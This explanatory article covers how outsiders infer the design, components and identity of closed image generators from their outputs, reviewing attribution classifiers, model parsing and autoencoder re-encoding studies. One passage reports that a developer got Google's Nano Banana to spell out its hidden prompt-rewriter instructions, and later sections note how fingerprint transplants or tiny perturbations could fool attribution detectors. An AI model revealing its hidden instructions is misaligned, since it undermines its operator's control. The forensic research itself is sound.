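# Reverse-engineering closed image generators from their outputs

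## How closed image generators work and what an outsider can observe

A closed image generator makes pictures from written requests, and its owner keeps its code, training data and weights (the numbers that training fixes in a neural network) private. OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Adobe sell access to such systems. Customers send a request and get a picture back, but they can't see inside the networks, which stay on the company's servers. Engineers call this black-box access. Reverse-engineering a closed generator means working out from its pictures how the company built it, what data it learned from, or which system made a particular image.

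People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so outsiders have plenty to study. But reverse-engineering a generator from its images is difficult because several programs handle each request, and each can add a trace to the pixels or erase one that an earlier program left.

### From the request to the finished file

In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked gpt-image-1.5, then OpenAI's newest image model, for "a raccoon with a double bass in a jazz bar rocking out". The picture, which cost about 20 cents, included several things he hadn't asked for: a black fedora and a vest on the raccoon, another raccoon musician in the background, and a neon sign that read "Jazz Club".

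A commercial system usually checks a request before it draws anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a September 2026 release, describes a language model that refuses requests that break the company's rules and another model that inspects both the inputs and the finished picture. Refusals leave no trace in any image, but they skew what an outsider can collect. When OpenAI tested the more precise of its two 2.5 models with prompts written to break the rules, the checks blocked 21.9% of the attempts, and nobody outside the company sees what the model draws in those cases.

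The next step is prompt rewriting, in which the provider automatically changes the user's request before it reaches the image model. The fedora may come from this step, since a program that expands twelve words into a full paragraph will add clothes and scenery. Or the image model may have added it unprompted, because jazz musicians in its training pictures often wear one. An outsider cannot tell which from a single picture. Occasionally, the hidden text appears more directly in the output. Willison describes a test in which the developer Max Woolf got Google's Nano Banana model to spell out its "General Principles" in refrigerator magnets. The half-garbled text included what look like instructions to a rewriter, with a ban on words such as "breathtaking". Some systems do more than reword the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode in which the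 system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. An outsider who types the same sentence into two services therefore cannot assume that both image models received it unchanged.

A text encoder, a network trained on language, then turns the prompt into lists of numbers that steer the image model. In some newer systems, a large language model does this job or produces the image itself. An outsider can observe this step indirectly, through mistakes in the images. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for an oval sphere between a rectangular prism and a pentagonal pyramid, and it got the pyramid wrong. If two products fail on the same odd requests, they may share a text encoder, but this is weak evidence by itself because they may just have similar gaps in their training data.

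The image model does the drawing, and most current ones use diffusion. During training, the developers take a clean picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as the step number $t$ rises. The network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from the noisy picture and the prompt. To make a new image, the system generates pure noise from a number called the seed, then removes the estimated noise a little at a time.

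Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, traces the usual remedy to 2022, when Robin Rombach and colleagues moved the process into a compressed space. Their method, latent diffusion, uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $E$ that compresses a picture $x$ into a small array of numbers $z = E(x)$ and a decoder $D$ that turns the array back into pixels. If the encoder turns a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three colour values each, into a grid of 128 by 128 points with 16 values each, the array holds a twelfth as many numbers as the picture. $D(z)$ can therefore only approximate $x$. The decoder fills in the missing fine detail in ways it learned in training, and these are among the best clues an outsider has.

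Autoregressive generation works differently. The system builds the image as a sequence of pieces called tokens, and predicts each from the prompt $c$ and the tokens before it:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, c)$$

According to Woolf, whom Willison quotes, Nano Banana is autoregressive and uses 1,290 tokens per image. An autoregressive model generates tokens one after another, which is also how a chatbot writes text. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, each token would cover about 813 pixels, a patch between 28 and 29 pixels on a side. A token that covers so much area cannot specify every pixel, so a decoder has to supply the detail.

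Hybrid systems combine the two designs. An autoregressive model lays out the image, and a diffusion head (a diffusion model attached to its output) produces the final picture. The image can therefore have diffusion-like texture even though an autoregressive model laid it out. Whether GPT-4o works this way is disputed. Chen and colleagues declined to guess, writing in 2025 that there was no definitive evidence about its design.

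The decoder runs after the image model and affects every pixel, so it should be easier to identify than the model. An upscaler (a network that enlarges the picture and generates detail to fill the new pixels) should be easier still, since it runs after the decoder. An upscaler can also hide the decoder's trace, as can ordinary handling such as the compression a social network applies to an upload.

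Finally, the provider labels the file. A watermark is a signal that the provider embeds in the pixels so that a detector can recognise it; OpenAI now uses SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. Metadata is stored alongside the pixels, usually as a signed record, in the C2PA format, of how the file was made and edited. A missing record proves very little because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a screenshot or a platform's re-encoding can remove it.

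### What an outsider can get hold of

At minimum, an investigator has only a found image. The prompt and seed are unknown, and someone may have cropped or recompressed the file. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) work under this restriction in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*. They look for a fingerprint, an unintended statistical trace that a generator leaves in its images, and liken it to the sensor noise that forensic examiners use to match a photograph to a camera.

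A paying customer can do more because they choose the prompts. For instance, asking for a flat grey square removes most of the content, so any remaining texture probably comes from the generator itself. They can also repeat a request a thousand times and look for what stays constant, or run the same prompts through other models whose workings are public. However, every picture they get from the closed generator has passed through the rewriter and the filters.

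Image editing is even more useful to the investigator because the input is known. The user uploads a picture, requests a small change, and compares the returned copy with the original pixel by pixel. If the service passed the whole picture through an encoder and a decoder, areas outside the requested change will also differ slightly, in a pattern characteristic of that autoencoder. Not every editing tool allows this comparison. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes an editor in which the user paints over the region to change and everything outside it stays intact. If the service does this by copying the original pixels back, the unpainted region carries no trace of the decoder.

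Some services show a preview while the image forms, which can hint at how the generator works. A blur that sharpens everywhere at once suggests diffusion, and a picture that fills in from the top suggests that the model generates tokens in sequence. The preview may, however, be a designed animation that doesn't reflect the actual process.

Generation time also provides evidence about a model's design. Black Forest Labs gives 2.7 seconds as the fastest time for a one-megapixel image and 13.0 seconds for a sixteen-megapixel image, which is about five times as long for sixteen times the pixels. A model that produced a fixed number of tokens per pixel sequentially would need roughly sixteen times as long. The figures are only modest evidence against that design, since a service can generate a small image and upscale it, or use more chips for a large job. In this case, Black Forest Labs has disclosed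 the type of model. Its *FLUX 3* (2026) presents the underlying system under the heading "flow models", which are closely related to diffusion models and learn to turn noise into an image along a smooth path.

Prices are a similar clue. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists OpenAI's price for image output as $30 per million tokens. At that rate, a three-cent charge means a thousand tokens, so a customer can work out how the token count changes with image size and quality. Black Forest Labs instead charges per image, starting at $0.015 for one megapixel. A company can define a billing token however it likes, so token pricing does not prove that a model is autoregressive.

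### What there is to find, and the need for something to compare it with

An investigator who claims to have "identified the model" behind a product may have identified a component, such as an autoencoder the product shares with a public model, the known model family the product descends from, or the exact model and version. Findings about training data, such as whether it included a particular photograph, need different tests because an image's texture provides almost no evidence about them.

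A shared component is easy to mistake for shared ancestry. Livne and colleagues trained a small network to tell 27 generators apart, then grouped the generators by how similar the network's internal measurements of their images were. Seven of the eight members of the Flux family, which Black Forest Labs began, were grouped together. One of the seven was HiDream, which is included because it reuses the Flux autoencoder. Someone who took the grouping as proof of descent would have wrongly concluded that HiDream descends from Flux. They would also have missed a real relative, the commercial Flux 1.1 Pro, which fell outside the group.

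Individual models can be told apart even when they share parts. In another collection, of 25 generators, roughly ten share the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL, an open latent diffusion model, yet the network still matched 98.9% of the images to the right generator. So something besides the decoder also contributes to the fingerprint. But the collection used a single group of settings for each generator, and Livne and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fingerprint comes from the weights and how much from choices such as the number of denoising steps. A change in a provider's settings might therefore look like a change of model.

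Nearly every method in the field identifies an unknown system by comparing it with known references. The investigator gathers images from known models, or runs known components, and reports which of these the unknown system resembles most. If the right answer is not among the references, the method can at best return something related to it. Livne and colleagues tested this by training a network on images from 17 generators and then showing it images from ten others. The network did worst on fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on new pictures. It confidently attributed their images to a related model from its training set.

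Good references for a closed system are hard to find because an investigator can collect its images but cannot run its components. Sometimes the maker provides a substitute. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a 5.6-billion-parameter model with public weights that shares core capabilities with the full commercial FLUX 3 Image. Klein is therefore an obvious reference for the larger model, but an investigator would still have to test whether the two use the same autoencoder.

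The same limit explains the main division in attribution, the task of deciding which generator made an image. Closed-set attribution assumes that the source is on a known list, while open-set attribution allows the answer "none of these". Suppose an archive holds 10,000 generated images, 100 from generator A and 9,900 from systems unknown to the investigator. A closed-set classifier whose list contains only A, B and C must assign every image to one of them. If it spreads the unknown images evenly, it labels 3,300 of them A. Even if it also labels all 100 of A's own images correctly, only about 3% of the images labelled A are really A's.

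An open-set classifier can decline to attribute an image to any generator it knows. Suppose generator A made 100 of 10,000 images, and the classifier correctly labels 95 of them. Suppose also that its false-positive rate, the share of images not made by A that it wrongly labels as A's, is 2%. It then mislabels 198 of the other 9,900 images, so only 95 of the 293 images labelled A, about a third, are A's. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten false alarms, and the label would be right about nine times in ten. When the images a test looks for are rare, even a 2% false-positive rate can make most of its positive results wrong, and accuracy on a closed list of generators does not reveal this problem.

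### The leading generators and what their makers disclose

OpenAI appears to lead at the end of 2026, judging by public rankings. In September, the newsletter The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's two Images 2.5 models held the top two leaderboard places, based on preliminary scores, with the company's GPT-Image-2 just behind. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November. Google's Nano Banana series is a main competitor. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 on 3 December and says it places above Nano Banana 2.1 in third-party Elo rankings, which score models from head-to-head comparisons. Wu and colleagues also list Midjourney V8.2, xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 among the commercial releases.

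OpenAI's clearest statement about architecture is more than a year and a half old. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, March 2025) places image generation "natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o and calls the generator an autoregressive model, unlike its diffusion-based predecessor DALL·E. It doesn't explain how the model's tokens become pixels, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 cover safety tests and provenance but don't name an architecture. The 2.5 card mentions training data from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, categories so broad that they exclude almost nothing.

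Black Forest Labs discloses more. Besides the flow-model description, it states that FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio within one architecture. It also licenses FLUX weights to companies to run and adapt on their own machines, so licensees can directly inspect parts of the system that everyone else has to infer.

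## Training classifiers to recognise a generator or its design settings

Two generators can draw the same scene equally well but leave different faint textures in their pictures. A classifier, a network trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into groups, can detect these differences. Researchers use classifiers for attribution, which means identifying the generator that made an image, and for model parsing, which means inferring the generator's design settings, such as its number of layers. Attribution works well on closed generators if the classifier's training data includes their images. Model parsing would reveal more about how a closed generator is built, but researchers have demonstrated it only on models whose designs they already knew.

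### Where a fingerprint comes from

One source of fingerprints is enlargement. A decoder that turns a 128 by 128 grid into a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels usually doubles the grid's width and height three times. One way to double a row of numbers is to put a zero between each pair of neighbours, then fill the gaps with a small filter whose weights the decoder learned in training. A flat stretch of row where every value is 100 becomes 100, 0, 100, 0. A filter that keeps each value and adds half of each neighbour restores 100 everywhere. But if the decoder learned a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 for one neighbour, the gaps fill only to 90, and the row becomes 100, 90, 100, 90. The flat area now has a stripe that repeats every two pixels, and the next doubling stretches that to four. Many decoders repeat each value instead of inserting zeros, which keeps flat areas flat but still distorts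 fine detail in a regular way.

Such patterns are easier to see in a power spectrum, which measures how much of an image consists of waves of each frequency:

$$P(u,v) = \left|\sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)}\right|^2$$

Here $x(m,n)$ is the brightness of the pixel in column $m$ and row $n$, and $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in cycles per pixel. Broad shapes appear at low frequencies and fine texture at high ones. Stripes that repeat every two pixels give a peak at 0.5. Livne and colleagues averaged the spectra of small patches from each of 25 generators and compared each average with the average for all 25. They found that every generator had its own stable pattern.

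Two decoders with the same layout still leave different patterns because training gives their filters different weights. Later processing leaves patterns too. Sharpening strengthens the high frequencies, and an upscaler adds its own texture. JPEG compression, which works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, and a decoder that enlarges its input eightfold can both leave a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. An investigator who finds a peak at an eighth of a cycle per pixel therefore can't assume that the decoder caused it.

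Researchers first studied these traces in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main steps. Ning Yu and colleagues showed in 2019 that GAN images carry fingerprints specific to the model, and Joel Frank and colleagues found consistent artefacts in the images' frequency spectrum in 2020. Tianyun Yang and colleagues then reported that a GAN's architecture leaves a trace that remains recognisable after retraining or fine-tuning.

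### Predicting design settings from an image

In *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (2021), Vishal Asnani and colleagues proposed that a classifier might infer a generator's architecture from any trace the architecture leaves in its images. Their system predicts 37 settings of a generator from a single image. One network estimates the image's fingerprint, and another predicts the settings from that fingerprint, using averages over clusters of generators. Their collection contained 116 generators.

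The 37 settings fall into three groups. Eighteen are yes-or-no choices about architecture, such as whether the network uses a particular normalisation method (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers). Nine are quantities, including the numbers of layers, filters and parameters. The other ten are yes-or-no choices about the loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors during training.

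*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) improved the method by using how settings depend on one another. For example, a network with more layers usually has more parameters, and designers rarely combine the L1 loss (the sum of absolute errors) with the L2 loss (the sum of squared errors).

Their network first runs filters three, five and seven pixels wide over the image. One branch keeps the image at full resolution because shrinking it would discard the fine traces. The network then converts its measurements into a graph in which each yes-or-no setting is one point and each numerical setting is three points, one for each range of values. A link runs from setting $L_i$ to setting $L_j$ if $P(L_j \mid L_i)$, the share of training generators with $L_i$ that also have $L_j$, is above a fixed threshold. Information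 passes along the links, so evidence for many layers also raises the estimate of the parameter count. The network also learns to merge related points (the L1 and L2 losses become "pixel-level loss") and separate them again before making its predictions.

Guo and colleagues extended the collection to 140 generators, with 1,000 images from each, by adding diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In each of four rounds, they trained a network on images from 125 generators and tested it on images from others. It correctly identified 83.3% of the loss-function choices and 77.5% of the architecture choices. Its estimates of numerical settings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were off by 0.120 on average. On the same test, the corresponding figures were 78.9%, 70.8% and 0.139 for Asnani and colleagues' earlier system, and 77.7%, 69.0% and 0.163 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

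These scores beat the alternatives, but an investigator could not reconstruct a design from them. At a score of 77.5%, about four of the 18 architecture answers for a typical image are wrong, and the investigator cannot tell which four. The error for the number of layers was 0.147, which would be about 15 layers if the deepest network in a collection had 100 more layers than the shallowest.

Some of the success may also come from recognising a type of model and filling in its usual settings. The architecture score (an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections) was 74.3% on the older collection of 116 generators, which contained no diffusion models, and rose to 79.5% when diffusion models were added. Guo and colleagues think this is because diffusion models have similar architectures, which makes their settings easier to predict. Filling in usual settings would be little help with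 a closed generator, where an investigator most wants to know about the unusual parts.

The parsing network was more convincing at a simpler task. Guo and colleagues used its predictions to decide whether two images came from the same generator, including generators outside the training data. This test was right for 85.9% of pairs. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, it identified 77.2% of the pairs that shared a source. An investigator could use such a test on two suspicious images without knowing what made either one.

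Guo and colleagues do not report checking their predictions against a closed commercial model, and such a check would be hard to do. They could score their network because they knew the true settings of the generators they tested. For a closed generator, someone would have to publish a prediction and then wait for the company to disclose the design, or ask a licensee who holds the weights. The list of settings also fits commercial systems poorly. Asnani and colleagues chose the 37 settings before latent diffusion became standard, and the list assumes one network with one number of layers. A commercial service may use a language model, an image model, a decoder and an upscaler to make a single picture, so it is unclear which of them a predicted layer count would describe. The prediction network also cannot identify a component missing from its list. Guo and colleagues give the example of LeakyReLU,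 a variant of a common operation between layers.

### Raw-Patch Attribution, step by step

Attribution is easier to check because the investigator knows which service supplied each test image. Raw-Patch Attribution (Livne and colleagues, August 2026) is a simple method and among the most accurate so far.

It first cuts the picture, at its original size, into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 256 patches. If the width or height is not a multiple of 64, the patches at the edges overlap so that no pixels are left out.

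Each patch then goes through a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over an image. This one has about 6 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as FLUX 3 Image Klein. Each of its three filter layers uses filters three pixels wide and halves the resolution. The last layer takes 1,024 measurements at every position, each based on an area of only 15 by 15 pixels, which is too small to show what the picture is about. The network averages each measurement over the patch, then turns the averages into one score, or logit, for each candidate generator.

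To reach a verdict on the whole picture, the method averages the logits over all the patches and chooses the generator with the highest result:

$$S_k = \sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_{i,k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the result for generator $k$, $\ell_{i,k}$ is that generator's logit in patch $i$, and the weights $w_i$ prevent overlapping patches from counting twice. If A's logit minus B's is +2 in one patch, −1 in another and +0.5 in a third, the total is +1.5, so the method chooses generator A even though one patch favoured B. The method was correct for 91.9% of test images with a single patch, 98.2% with 16 patches and 98.9% with all of them.

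Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 750 images from each generator. At the 20 cents Willison paid per image from gpt-image-1.5, 750 images would cost $150. Training on 75 instead lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, so about $15 worth of images may be enough to add a commercial service to the classifier.

Raw-Patch Attribution scored 98.9% on DRAGON, a 2025 collection by Giulia Bertazzini and colleagues with images from 25 diffusion models. Every model received the same captions, so the classifier could not tell the models apart by subject. The best competing method, DE-FAKE, scored 62.0%, although it also uses the prompt. The other main test used OpenFake, which Victor Livernoche and colleagues gathered from many sources. It covers 27 generators, including closed ones such as GPT Image 1, Midjourney 7 and Imagen 4, with a wide range of prompts and image sizes. Raw-Patch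 Attribution scored 95.0% on this collection. In both tests, about 85% of its errors were confusions between models in the same family or neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion.

DRAGON is the better controlled experiment, but OpenFake is more relevant to closed generators. OpenFake's images come from different places, so the classifier may have learned traces of how websites resized or compressed the files as well as traces of the generators. Livne and colleagues don't know which settings produced the images, so they can't rule out that the settings had similar effects.

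### What the classifier responds to

Livne and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using a smaller version of DRAGON with 75 training images per generator. Training on whole pictures gave 51.7% accuracy, while training on 64-pixel patches gave 98.6%. Smaller patches give the method more votes to average, but individually they don't contain a clearer fingerprint. A single 128-pixel patch was slightly more accurate than a single 64-pixel patch.

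They also tried replacing the raw pixels with the output of other networks. Raw pixels gave 91.3% in this comparison, the encoders of three diffusion systems gave 80.6% to 89.5%, and CLIP, a network that links pictures to captions, gave 55.6%. CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows, but it appears to discard much of the texture that identifies the generator.

Filtering the images also suggested that the classifier relies on fine texture. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the team removed the lower half of the frequency range, which holds most of the visible content, and to 13.8% when they removed the upper half, compared with 4% for random guessing.

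The most direct test moved a fingerprint from one picture to another. The team took the low frequencies of a host picture $x_h$ and added the high frequencies of a picture $x_d$ from a donor generator:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{LPF}(x_h) + \alpha\,\mathrm{HPF}(x_d)$$

LPF is a filter that keeps frequencies below 0.25 cycles per pixel, HPF keeps those above it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the transplant. The host was a photograph, a flat grey field or an image from another generator. As $\alpha$ rose, the classifier increasingly attributed the image to the donor, whatever the host showed. The effect weakened but persisted when the team shuffled the donor's texture in eight-pixel blocks. So most of the signal is local texture, and its exact position in the image matters little.

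This is good evidence that the classifier responds to a fingerprint and not to subject or style. It also suggests that someone with a few images from a closed generator could add the fine texture of those images to another picture, which might make the classifier wrongly attribute the picture to that generator. Livne and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate attempts to fool it.

### Why models with the same autoencoder still differ

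About ten of the DRAGON generators share the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL, yet the classifier tells them apart. A shared decoder $D$ turns the same compressed array $z$ into the same picture $D(z)$, so any difference between two systems' decoded pictures must come from their arrays. One image model may leave more residual noise than another, or produce less fine variation, and the decoded textures then differ slightly. Processing after the decoder could add further differences.

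The image model's weights are an obvious cause, but differences in default settings, such as the number of denoising steps, could also contribute. Livne and colleagues did not vary the settings of a single model, so they could not separate the two effects.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, use a different kind of test. Their method, SpCon, passes an image through a candidate's autoencoder twice and measures how the image changes. They tried it on three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with identical autoencoders and scored it with AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random image from the target above a random image from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55 for the Medium and Large versions, depending on which reference images the test used, and between 0.65 and 0.77 for comparisons with Large Turbo.

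SpCon mostly measures the autoencoder, so it has little basis for distinguishing two models that share one. A classifier trained on the finished pixels can use any other difference between the models. The classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether it has recognised the decoder, the image model or the settings, and identifying the decoder requires a separate test.

### Closed generators missing from the training data

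A commercial provider can release a new model at any time, so a useful classifier must be able to flag images from generators it wasn't trained on. To test this, Livne and colleagues randomly drew 17 generators from OpenFake to serve as known and ten as unknown, and did this five times. The classifier labelled an image unknown if its confidence in the most likely generator fell below a threshold.

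They summarised the results as the area under a curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of known images that the classifier attributes correctly against the share of unknown images it wrongly accepts. A perfect classifier would score 1. Theirs averaged 0.875, and the best of the five choices reached 0.918.

The average hides large differences between closed generators. The table shows how often the classifier rejected images from each one when it was missing from the training data. The threshold was set to reject 5% of images from known generators. Each figure is based on one to three of the five rounds, so small differences between figures mean little.

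| Generator missing from training | Images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Ideogram 3 | 88% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 84% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| Imagen 3 | 64% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The result for Midjourney 6 is easy to explain, because Midjourney 7 was still in the training data and probably has a similar fingerprint. The results for DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 are more worrying, because the classifier assigned nearly all of their images to other generators with high confidence. Nobody outside the companies can say whether a shared component caused this. When the team grouped images by the network's internal measurements, without using labels, DALL·E 3 still formed a clean group, so the measurements captured a difference that the confidence score didn't reflect.

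Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, studied the opposite mistake, attributing other generators' images to DALL·E 3. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's measurements of 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 images from each of three other generators. It separated DALL·E 3 from those three almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to about 0.925 against Midjourney and Adobe Firefly and to 0.862 against Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP performed poorly in Livne and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that the choice of measurements is partly responsible for the drop.

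Thieu and colleagues then added unlabelled images of the kind an investigator might collect online. They trained the classifier to treat all of these as not from DALL·E 3, even though some were, and limited how much its performance on the labelled images could drop. The scores rose to 0.936 for Midjourney, 0.942 for Firefly and 0.903 for Stable Diffusion XL. The added images included some from all three generators, so the gain doesn't show that the method would handle a new one.

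Thieu and colleagues relay OpenAI's report that its internal DALL·E 3 classifier also wrongly flagged about 5–10% of images from other AI models. If 100 of 10,000 generated images in an archive came from DALL·E 3, that rate would produce 495 to 990 false alarms, so at most about one in six flagged images would be from DALL·E 3.

Once an investigator knows about a new generator, they can add it to a classifier fairly quickly. Livne and colleagues retrained only the final step of their network, which took about two minutes. The network identified the ten added generators with 85.1% accuracy, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. With only ten example images from each of nine generators in another collection, the method scored about 72%, compared with 54% for LIDA, a system by Wang, Cheng and colleagues. LIDA keeps only the three lowest bits of each colour value, which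 retain little of the picture's content, and looks for the most similar examples in a database.

### New subjects, damaged files and newer models

High scores on clean test images can be misleading. For *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (May 2026) built a collection of about 640,000 images, including generated images from 31 models, 14 of them commercial, and trained 13 existing methods on it. The methods averaged 90.4% on clean test images, but the average fell to 47.3% when the team shrank, blurred or compressed them.

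The score fell slightly further, to 45.6%, when the training images showed only one kind of subject and the test images showed others. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 89.7% in the standard test but 22.1% when the subjects differed. After training on cats, it did better on dogs and wild animals than on less similar subjects. Evidently it had learned how each generator draws cats, as well as any fingerprint the generator leaves.

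Mou and colleagues did not test Raw-Patch Attribution, so these results don't directly refute it. There are reasons to expect it to do better on new subjects. It measures areas too small to contain a cat, and PatchForensics, which also works on small regions, was among the best methods in the subject test at 69.9%. Mou and colleagues also reduced every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, which can remove fine texture that Livne and colleagues keep. But PatchForensics still scored far below its 93.8% in the standard test, and Livne and colleagues never held back a subject in this way.

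Damage to the file is a more serious problem for a method that depends on fine texture. Livne and colleagues trained a second version on compressed, blurred and resized copies. It scored 98.0% on clean images and lost accuracy gradually as the damage increased, with the lowest accuracy under heavy blur. This version relied on coarser texture than the original did. With the upper half of the frequency range removed, it still scored 83.3%, against 13.8% for the original. Mou and colleagues saw a similar benefit from training on altered images. Omni-DFA, which is trained this way, averaged 90.0% on their damaged images, while most other methods scored below 50%.

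However, Livne and colleagues applied only one kind of alteration at a time, and a picture that has been shared across several websites has usually been altered in more than one way. In November, Wang, Yang and colleagues tested SpCon on pictures with successive alterations. Its best version had an average AUROC of 0.984 after one alteration, 0.863 after two, and 0.643 after three, such as added noise, then resizing, then JPEG compression. For pictures sent through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook, the average was 0.973. These figures come from public models because SpCon needs a copy of the candidate's autoencoder. Tests on single alterations don't show whether Raw-Patch Attribution would do better or worse than SpCon on pictures altered several times.

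Deliberate tampering is even harder to resist. An attacker who knew every detail of SpCon could lower its AUROC from nearly 1 on clean images to 0.31 by changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255. An attacker with only public information did much less damage.

Newer generators may also leave weaker traces. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that texture and model-specific traces have become less reliable in systems such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. They studied how to tell real images from generated ones, which is a different task, since an attribution classifier needs only some consistent difference between generators. Still, the newest OpenAI model in these attribution tests is GPT-Image-1.5, several releases behind Images 2.6, so the 95.0% on OpenFake may not hold for the services people use now.

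### What a name says about design

A classifier attributes a picture to GPT Image 1 because the picture's texture resembles that of earlier pictures with the same label. It would work equally well if the label were "generator 14". None of its 1,024 measurements corresponds to a number of layers or a type of decoder, and the training data doesn't include either. This is why a classifier can recognise OpenAI's images while researchers still disagree about whether GPT-4o has a diffusion head.

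Identifying a generator by name is informative when its design has already been published. If an unfamiliar product's images match those of an open model, the investigator can read that model's code and test whether the product behaves the same way. For a closed generator, the closest substitute for design information is how closely it resembles other models.

Livne and colleagues' tree of the 27 OpenFake generators gives such positions. The network had no information about which models were related. The tree put most of the Flux family in one group and the five variants of Stable Diffusion XL in another. It placed Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a new architecture and autoencoder, away from the older Stable Diffusion models. When the team rebuilt the tree 1,000 times from resampled images, 21 of its 26 internal branches appeared at least 95% of the time.

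The method was less reliable at counting unknown sources. Given images from ten generators that weren't in its training data, it found between five and nine groups, mainly because it grouped generators from the same family together. So an investigator who finds one group can't conclude that one model made all the images.

Similarity is also only a clue, as HiDream's place among the Flux models showed. To learn which part a closed generator shares with the models it resembles, an investigator has to test a suspected component from a public model on the closed generator's pictures.

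## Identifying the autoencoder by re-encoding an image

An autoencoder slightly alters a photograph when compressing and restoring it, but barely alters a picture that its own decoder produced. An investigator can pass a closed generator's pictures through a public autoencoder and measure how much they change. If they hardly change, the generator may use the same autoencoder. The investigator doesn't need to access the closed model or train a classifier. Researchers have tried this on Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and DALL·E 3, and only Midjourney's images gave a strong match.

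### Why a second pass changes so little

Consider a simple autoencoder for rows of four pixels. Its encoder stores the average of each pair, and its decoder writes each average twice. A row from a photograph with the values 7, 17, 15, 25 is stored as 12, 20 and comes back as 12, 12, 20, 20, so every pixel is off by 5. Passing the new row through the same autoencoder changes nothing, because the decoder always produces equal pairs and the encoder can store those exactly.

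Another autoencoder could have the same encoder but a decoder that writes each average minus 1 and then plus 1. It would turn the row 12, 12, 20, 20 into 11, 13, 19, 21, so every pixel would be off by 1. The autoencoder that produced the row reconstructs it more accurately than this one does, even though the two share an encoder.

Real autoencoders learn how to compress, and their second pass is never perfect, but the same reasoning applies. The reconstruction error of an image $x$ under candidate $i$ is

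$$\Delta_i(x) = d\big(x,\; D_i(E_i(x))\big)$$

where $E_i$ and $D_i$ are the candidate's encoder and decoder and $d$ measures the difference between two images. To decide which candidate fits best, the investigator picks the one with the smallest error:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \Delta_i(x)$$

Like a closed-set classifier, this rule always picks one of the candidates. The photograph in the example has an error of 5 under one autoencoder and 4 under the other, so the rule would assign it to the second, although neither produced it. To reject every candidate, the investigator also needs a threshold, usually set from the errors of real photographs.

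### AEROBLADE and Midjourney

In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) reported the first result on a closed generator. They used three public autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1, an open model whose autoencoder has a different design. They tested 1,000 images from each of four open models and from Midjourney versions 4, 5 and 5.1. The Midjourney images came from the company's public Discord server.

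For the open models, the autoencoder that the model uses had the smallest error on every image. For Midjourney, whose autoencoder is not public, Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder had the smallest error on 99.9% of images from version 4, 99.7% from version 5 and 99.5% from version 5.1. Ricker and colleagues concluded that Midjourney's autoencoder appears to be similar to Stable Diffusion 2's.

The word "similar" was sensible because the rule compared only three candidate autoencoders. The comparison also included no images from an unrelated generator, which would have shown how often the rule selects Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder when none of the three is correct.

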